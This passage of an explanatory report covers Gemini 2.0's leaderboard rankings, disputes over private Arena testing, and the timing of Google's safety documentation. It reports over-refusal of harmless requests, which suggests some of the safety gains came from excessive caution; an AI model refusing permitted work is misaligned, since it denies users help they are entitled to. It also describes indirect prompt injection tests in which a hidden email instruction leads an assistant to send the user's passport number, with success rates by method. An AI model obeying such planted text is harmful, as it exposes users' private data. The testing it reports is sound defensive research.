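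The length difference is measured relative to the total length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. Length had by far the largest effect of the four.

Exp-1114 fell from shared first place to fourth under style control, which suggests that its presentation had won it many votes. Exp-1206 and the December version of Flash Thinking both stayed in first place, while Flash slipped from third to fourth. The January version of Flash Thinking also did less well under style control, which suggests that length and formatting had been helping it. The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* (2025) wrongly interpreted this drop as a sign that the model needed to improve its formatting.

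The adjustment can also go too far. Li and his colleagues warn that an answer may be longer for a good reason, such as explaining each step of a solution. In that case, style control takes away credit that the model deserves.

When Google released the final version of Flash, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick wrote that the model was concise by default, which made it cheaper and easier to use, but that developers could prompt it to be wordier for better results in chat. Google therefore chose the default style it thought best for most customers, even though wordier answers win more votes.

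### Private tests and Google's share of the data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) audited the Arena using data on 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Its main objection was to private testing. Developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each scored, and release only the best. The Arena did not publish the other scores.

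This can inflate a score even if the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck and the highest of ten is likely to be a lucky one. The researchers demonstrated the role of luck by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them.

To find the hidden models, the researchers collected about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. They attributed 27 hidden models to Meta and ten to Google. None of Google's ten can be tied to Gemini 2.0 with confidence. One model's answers identified it as Gemma, Google's family of openly available models, and Sharma reported that another, "nebula", was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Answers from the other eight indicated only that Google had trained them.

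The best candidates are "enigma" and "goblin", though the only evidence is their timing. On January 31, five days before Google released 2.0 Pro, they appeared in 34% and 24% of the battles the researchers collected.

The search also started too late to catch any tests of Exp-1206 or the first Flash Thinking. In November, TestingCatalog, a website that tracks unreleased AI products, reported seeing two anonymous Google models, "Secret Chatbot" and "Mystery Gemini 3", between the releases of Exp-1114 and Exp-1121 (*experimental ai models from openai and google flood lmarena*, 2024). Singh and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to top the ranking twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once. Google probably did choose Exp-1121 from several versions, but the number is unknown.

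How much this helped is disputed. The audit includes a simulation in which testing many versions adds 50 to 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also notes, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error, but a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores still benefits from the error.

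The operators' estimate is the better guide to Google's case because it is based on how the Arena calculates scores, and Google seems to have tested far fewer than 50 versions. A few points could still decide who came first, since Flash Thinking was only 8 points ahead of GPT-4o in February.

The audit's other objection was that developers received unequal shares of Arena data. When a model takes part in a battle, its developer can see the prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. Developers can use this data to prepare for future votes, since people often ask the same things. Of the prompts the researchers saw in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January.

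"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment in which three copies of a small Cohere model were trained with Arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the examples. On 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model from Meta. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. The Arena's operators replied that an AI model had judged these comparisons, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. It is still good evidence that a developer can train for this kind of prompt without making a model better in general, though not that Google did so.

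Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of Google whose models ranked lower, and they acknowledged that the project grew out of Cohere's experience with the Arena. The operators denied favoring anyone. They said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under rules that had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models since January. They also said they showed the best models more often because users preferred it.

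They also promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only for developers that had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The audit found ten for Google, too few for this rule to apply. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asked for a simpler note beside each top model, giving the number of versions tested and all their scores. This would have answered most of the questions about Google's models.

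### What first place was worth

Google's first places show that, in short chats, people liked its models' answers at least as much as those of any rival in the ranking. This is useful to know about a chatbot, and Chiang and colleagues found that the Arena's voters largely agreed with experts. But the votes tested few of the abilities that Google advertised for Gemini 2.0, and they didn't cover agent tasks such as booking a flight. In the Arena's early data, the average prompt was 95 tokens long and most conversations ended after one exchange. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, a tiny fraction of Flash's context window.

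The models ranked differently on web programming. In December 2024 the same organizers opened WebDev Arena, where two models each build a small web application and the visitor tries both before voting. Willison (2025), in *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*, recorded the scores on December 16, ten days after Exp-1206 had taken first place in the main Arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1213 points, Exp-1206 had 1017, and 2.0 Flash was tied for third with about 973. With that lead, Claude would beat Exp-1206 about three times out of four. In ordinary chats, Exp-1114 had beaten the same Claude model 62% of the time.

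Another ranking comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models from different companies and publishes how many tokens each model processes. At the end of April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the monthly list with 1.21 trillion tokens, although it was only 20th in the Arena. Gemini 2.0 Flash was second with 1.04 trillion, about twice as many as GPT-4o mini. Low prices encourage heavy use, and a single large customer can move these figures. Still, many developers were choosing Flash for their products almost three months after its general release, when newer models had replaced Google's experimental ones at the top of the Arena.

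## What safety documentation Google published, and when

Anyone could run Gemini 2.0 on a benchmark or vote on its answers, but outsiders relied mostly on Google's own documents for information about safety testing. These are mainly model cards, which briefly describe a model's design, test results, limits and safety evaluations, and technical reports, which cover a whole family of models at greater length. The model card for 2.0 Flash is dated April 15, 2025, almost ten weeks after the model became generally available. Whether the delay broke a promise depends on the wording of two sets of voluntary commitments.

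### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, Google and several other AI companies made a series of commitments to the Biden administration. One, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

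The commitments cover a model only if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and they give GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, so it makes more sense to compare each model with its rivals at the time of release. Nolan and Kahn (2025) read the text this way in their Fortune article, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. On that reading, none of Flash, Flash Thinking and 2.0 Pro clearly qualified, because OpenAI's o1 was ahead of them all on Epoch AI's index. Flash Thinking has the best case, since it took first place in Chatbot Arena. If the frontier instead means the 2023 models given as examples, all three qualified easily.

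In May 2024, Google and 15 other organizations signed a further set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which includes models that only equal the best. It is hard to argue that Gemini 2.0 fell short of this standard, because Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists it among the company's "frontier models". The document does not specify which members of the Gemini 2.0 family this covers.

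The Seoul commitments cover more models than the White House commitments but require less. Companies agreed to report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to "provide public transparency" on how they assess and manage severe risks. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks. The commitments set no deadline and do not require a separate report for each model. It is therefore hard to argue that a late model card breaches them, though failing to disclose anything about results and outside testers is harder to defend.

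In its February 2025 *Responsible AI Progress Report*, Google wrote that it publishes model cards for its "most capable models and open models". That same month, it introduced 2.0 Pro as its best model yet for coding and complex prompts.

### Four months of descriptions without results

| Date | Publication | Safety results for Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2024 | Launch post | None |
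| February 4, 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 2.0 | None |
| February 5, 2025 | Post on the general availability of 2.0 Flash | None |
| April 15, 2025 | Model card for 2.0 Flash | Changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| June 2025 | Technical report on Gemini 2.5 | Several tests of Flash and Flash-Lite |

In the December launch post, Pichai and his colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they were performing "extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations". They said an internal committee had helped identify risks, and Google was using Gemini 2.0 to attack its own models and then generate training data to fix the weaknesses. Google was also training the web agent Mariner to put the user's instructions ahead of malicious ones hidden in websites or emails. The post gave no failure rates or findings about dangerous capabilities.

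On February 4, 2025, Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for testing whether models could cause severe harm. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the update came a week before an international AI summit in Paris. Companies at an earlier summit in Seoul had agreed to publish such frameworks by the Paris summit, but Google had already published one in May 2024.

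Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. One level is the ability to cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Others concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the acceleration of AI research, and AI systems that purposely undermine human control. Google tests its strongest models regularly and sets an alert threshold for each level so that it can prepare before a model reaches it. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk enough, and a governance body must accept it before the model becomes generally available.

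In the Framework, Google does not promise to publish test results for each model. It says only that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google could therefore follow the Framework fully without publishing any of Gemini 2.0's test results.

The next day, Google announced Flash's general availability, with two more paragraphs on safety. It had trained the 2.0 models with a technique in which Gemini criticizes its own responses, and said this improved how the models handled sensitive requests. It was also using automated attacks to look for security risks. It again gave no results. Google published the model card 69 days after this announcement and 125 days after the experimental release.

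### What the model card contains

The safety section of the six-page card lists the kinds of tests Google ran before release, including attacks by human specialists and automated systems, and "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the team that developed the model. These evaluators keep their prompts secret, so the developers cannot train the model to pass. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results and decided on the release.

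For the automated tests run during development, Google published these changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Test | Change in 2.0 Flash | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations in text answers | −1.0 points | Better |
| Safety violations across several languages | −1.0 points | Better |
| Safety violations in text answers about images | +1.5 points | Worse |
| Tone of refusals | +1.5 points | Better |
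| Following instructions while remaining safe | No change | Same |

The card does not give the underlying rates, so a one-point drop could mean that violations fell from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 39%. Google also says that violations involving images remained low overall, but gives no number.

Google lists over-refusal and tone as Flash's main safety limitations. The model sometimes refused harmless requests, such as "Do I sound Italian?", and its refusals could still sound preachy.

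The card's only line on dangerous capabilities lists Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests. It does not report whether Flash reached an alert threshold. Google promised a technical report for the model family and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences".

### What the June report added

The 2.0 models share a technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, with their successors. It dates from June 2025, about six months after Flash's first release and more than four months after its general availability. Combining the two generations made some sense, because Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes 2.5 Pro as "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series". But it meant that developers built on Flash for months before they could read the details.

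Google compared Flash with 1.5 Flash this time and used updated tests, so the figures are not comparable with those in the card. Safety violations in English text fell by 12.7%, but violations in answers about images rose by 5.2%, none of them egregious according to Google. The score for helpfulness and following instructions fell by 13.2% for Flash and 19.7% for Flash-Lite. Google concluded that the 2.0 models were "substantially safer" than the 1.5 models but refused a wide variety of harmless requests.

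These two findings are probably connected, since a model that refuses more requests has fewer chances to break a rule. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse less. It scored 13.6% higher than 1.5 Flash on helpfulness, and its violations in English text fell by only 8.2%. Some of the apparent safety gain in Gemini 2.0 therefore likely came from excessive caution.

The report does give some absolute rates from tests that used other Gemini models to try to draw dangerous content out of Flash. Flash's responses violated Google's policy in 25.2% of cases, compared with 38.3% for 1.5 Flash and 43.5% for 1.5 Pro. Because these were deliberate attacks, ordinary users would see far fewer violations.

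Google also checked how often the models repeat their training data. The 2.0 and 2.5 models repeated it much less often than earlier ones, and Google found no personal information in the repeated passages. In bias tests, the newer models made fewer unfounded guesses about people in photos than Gemini 1.5 did. They were more likely to make such guesses about people with lighter skin.

The report has a full table of Framework evaluations only for 2.5 Pro, which reached none of the critical levels but crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. Since 2.5 Pro was markedly stronger than 2.0 Pro, the 2.0 models almost certainly stayed below the critical levels too, but readers have to infer this from tests of the later model. On biological, radiological and nuclear topics, Google noted that much of what 2.5 Pro provided was already obtainable from 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. Google judged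 that no Gemini model could consistently help someone through the most difficult steps.

Outside groups tested 2.0 Pro, which Google never supported for production use. They did not test Flash-Lite or Flash, though Flash was one of the most heavily used models on OpenRouter in spring 2025. Google said that its external testing program covers the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, and that it had not included any Flash model by June 2025. The detailed findings Google published from outside testers concern 2.5 Pro.

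### Hidden instructions and hacking exercises

For a model family built for agents, the most worrying results concern indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read while working for another person. Google simulated an assistant that could summarize a user's emails and send new ones. The attacker sent the user an email containing hidden instructions, and the attack succeeded if the assistant then sent the attacker the user's passport number.

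Google developed the malicious emails with three automated methods and tested the best ones on 500 new conversations. The table shows how often they succeeded. The figures for 1.5 Flash are derived from the changes Google reported.

| Method | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly persuasive wording | 96.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% |
| Random text added to a direct request | 84.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% |
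| Creative scenarios, such as role-play | 82.2% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% |

Flash resisted two of the methods better than its predecessor did, but the third almost always succeeded. The third is also the most realistic, because it needs only the text the model writes, while the other two require the attacker to know how likely the model is to comply.

Google attributed the increase to Flash's greater ability, which gave creative attacks more to exploit. It thought Flash-Lite did better on two of the methods because the model was less capable, not because it had stronger defenses. Google added training against these attacks for Gemini 2.5, and the attacks' success rates dropped but stayed above 30% in most cases.

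This test measured only the model's own ability to resist, in one artificial setting, and did not involve Mariner or any other Google product. But an agent that reads websites and emails will constantly encounter text written by strangers. Google had acknowledged the problem in the launch post, and Flash's results suggest it was far from solved when the company started selling the model to developers.

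Google also tested hacking skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which an AI agent breaks into a simulated server to find a hidden piece of information. On the sets at college or graduate level, the 2.0 models did about as well as their successors, and 2.5 Pro solved 85 of 89 challenges. The hardest set was too difficult for both generations, and 2.5 Pro solved one challenge in 13. A challenge counted as solved if a model succeeded in any of several attempts.

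Because these sets were either too easy or too hard, Google added a benchmark of 48 challenges covering skills such as gathering information about a target and avoiding detection. The 2.5 models did significantly better on it than the 2.0 models, but the size of the gap is uncertain because Google left five challenges out of 2.0 Pro's results. Together the tests suggest that Gemini 2.0 could handle student exercises but was far less capable than an experienced professional.

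### The criticism and Google's replies

Google drew the sharpest criticism for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card on March 25, 2025. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible" in recent memory. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn reported that it apparently violated Google's commitments. They quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who found it particularly disappointing that companies were failing to keep their voluntary promises. When the card appeared a week later, Fortune reported that Bankston considered it "meager". Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covered an August letter in which a group of British lawmakers complained about the delay.

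Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Its more specific replies were about 2.5 Pro, but they can be checked against 2.0 Flash, which also had no model card until mid-April.

*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, records that Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch one explanation on April 3, that 2.5 Pro was still experimental. That explanation does not apply to 2.0 Flash. Google DeepMind's Framework defines general availability as public deployment "intended for production use", and by April 3 Flash had been generally available for eight weeks and Flash-Lite for five.

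The explanation fits Flash Thinking and 2.0 Pro, since neither left the experimental stage, but it also means the policy exempts models that the public can use. Google offered 2.0 Pro for ten months before shutting it down, and the policy never required a model card for it. Nor did the policy require one for Flash Thinking when Google built the free version of Deep Research on it in March 2025. According to Fortune, the British lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it.

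Google's other main reply was that it had tested 2.5 Pro before release. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that this included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that documentation was coming. The Flash card describes the same kinds of pre-release tests, and there is no reason to doubt that they took place. But the White House and Seoul commitments cover reporting as well as testing, so this reply answers only half of the complaint. In August, Google told Fortune that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, check its models. In June, it had written that its external testing program had not yet covered the Flash models.

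Google could have argued more convincingly that Flash, a cheap model weaker than o1, fell outside the White House commitments. OpenAI made a similar argument when it decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". But Google's argument would have contradicted its launch post, which called Gemini 2.0 "our most capable model yet", and the Seoul commitments would still have applied.

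The Flash card came out six days after Nolan and Kahn's article and a day before the card for 2.5 Pro. Public pressure may have sped up its release, although Google had already promised documentation for 2.5 Pro by then.

Google has since revised the Frontier Safety Framework twice, in September 2025 and April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, judges it an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin. It also finds that the Framework still relies on Google's internal judgment, with limited accountability outside the company.
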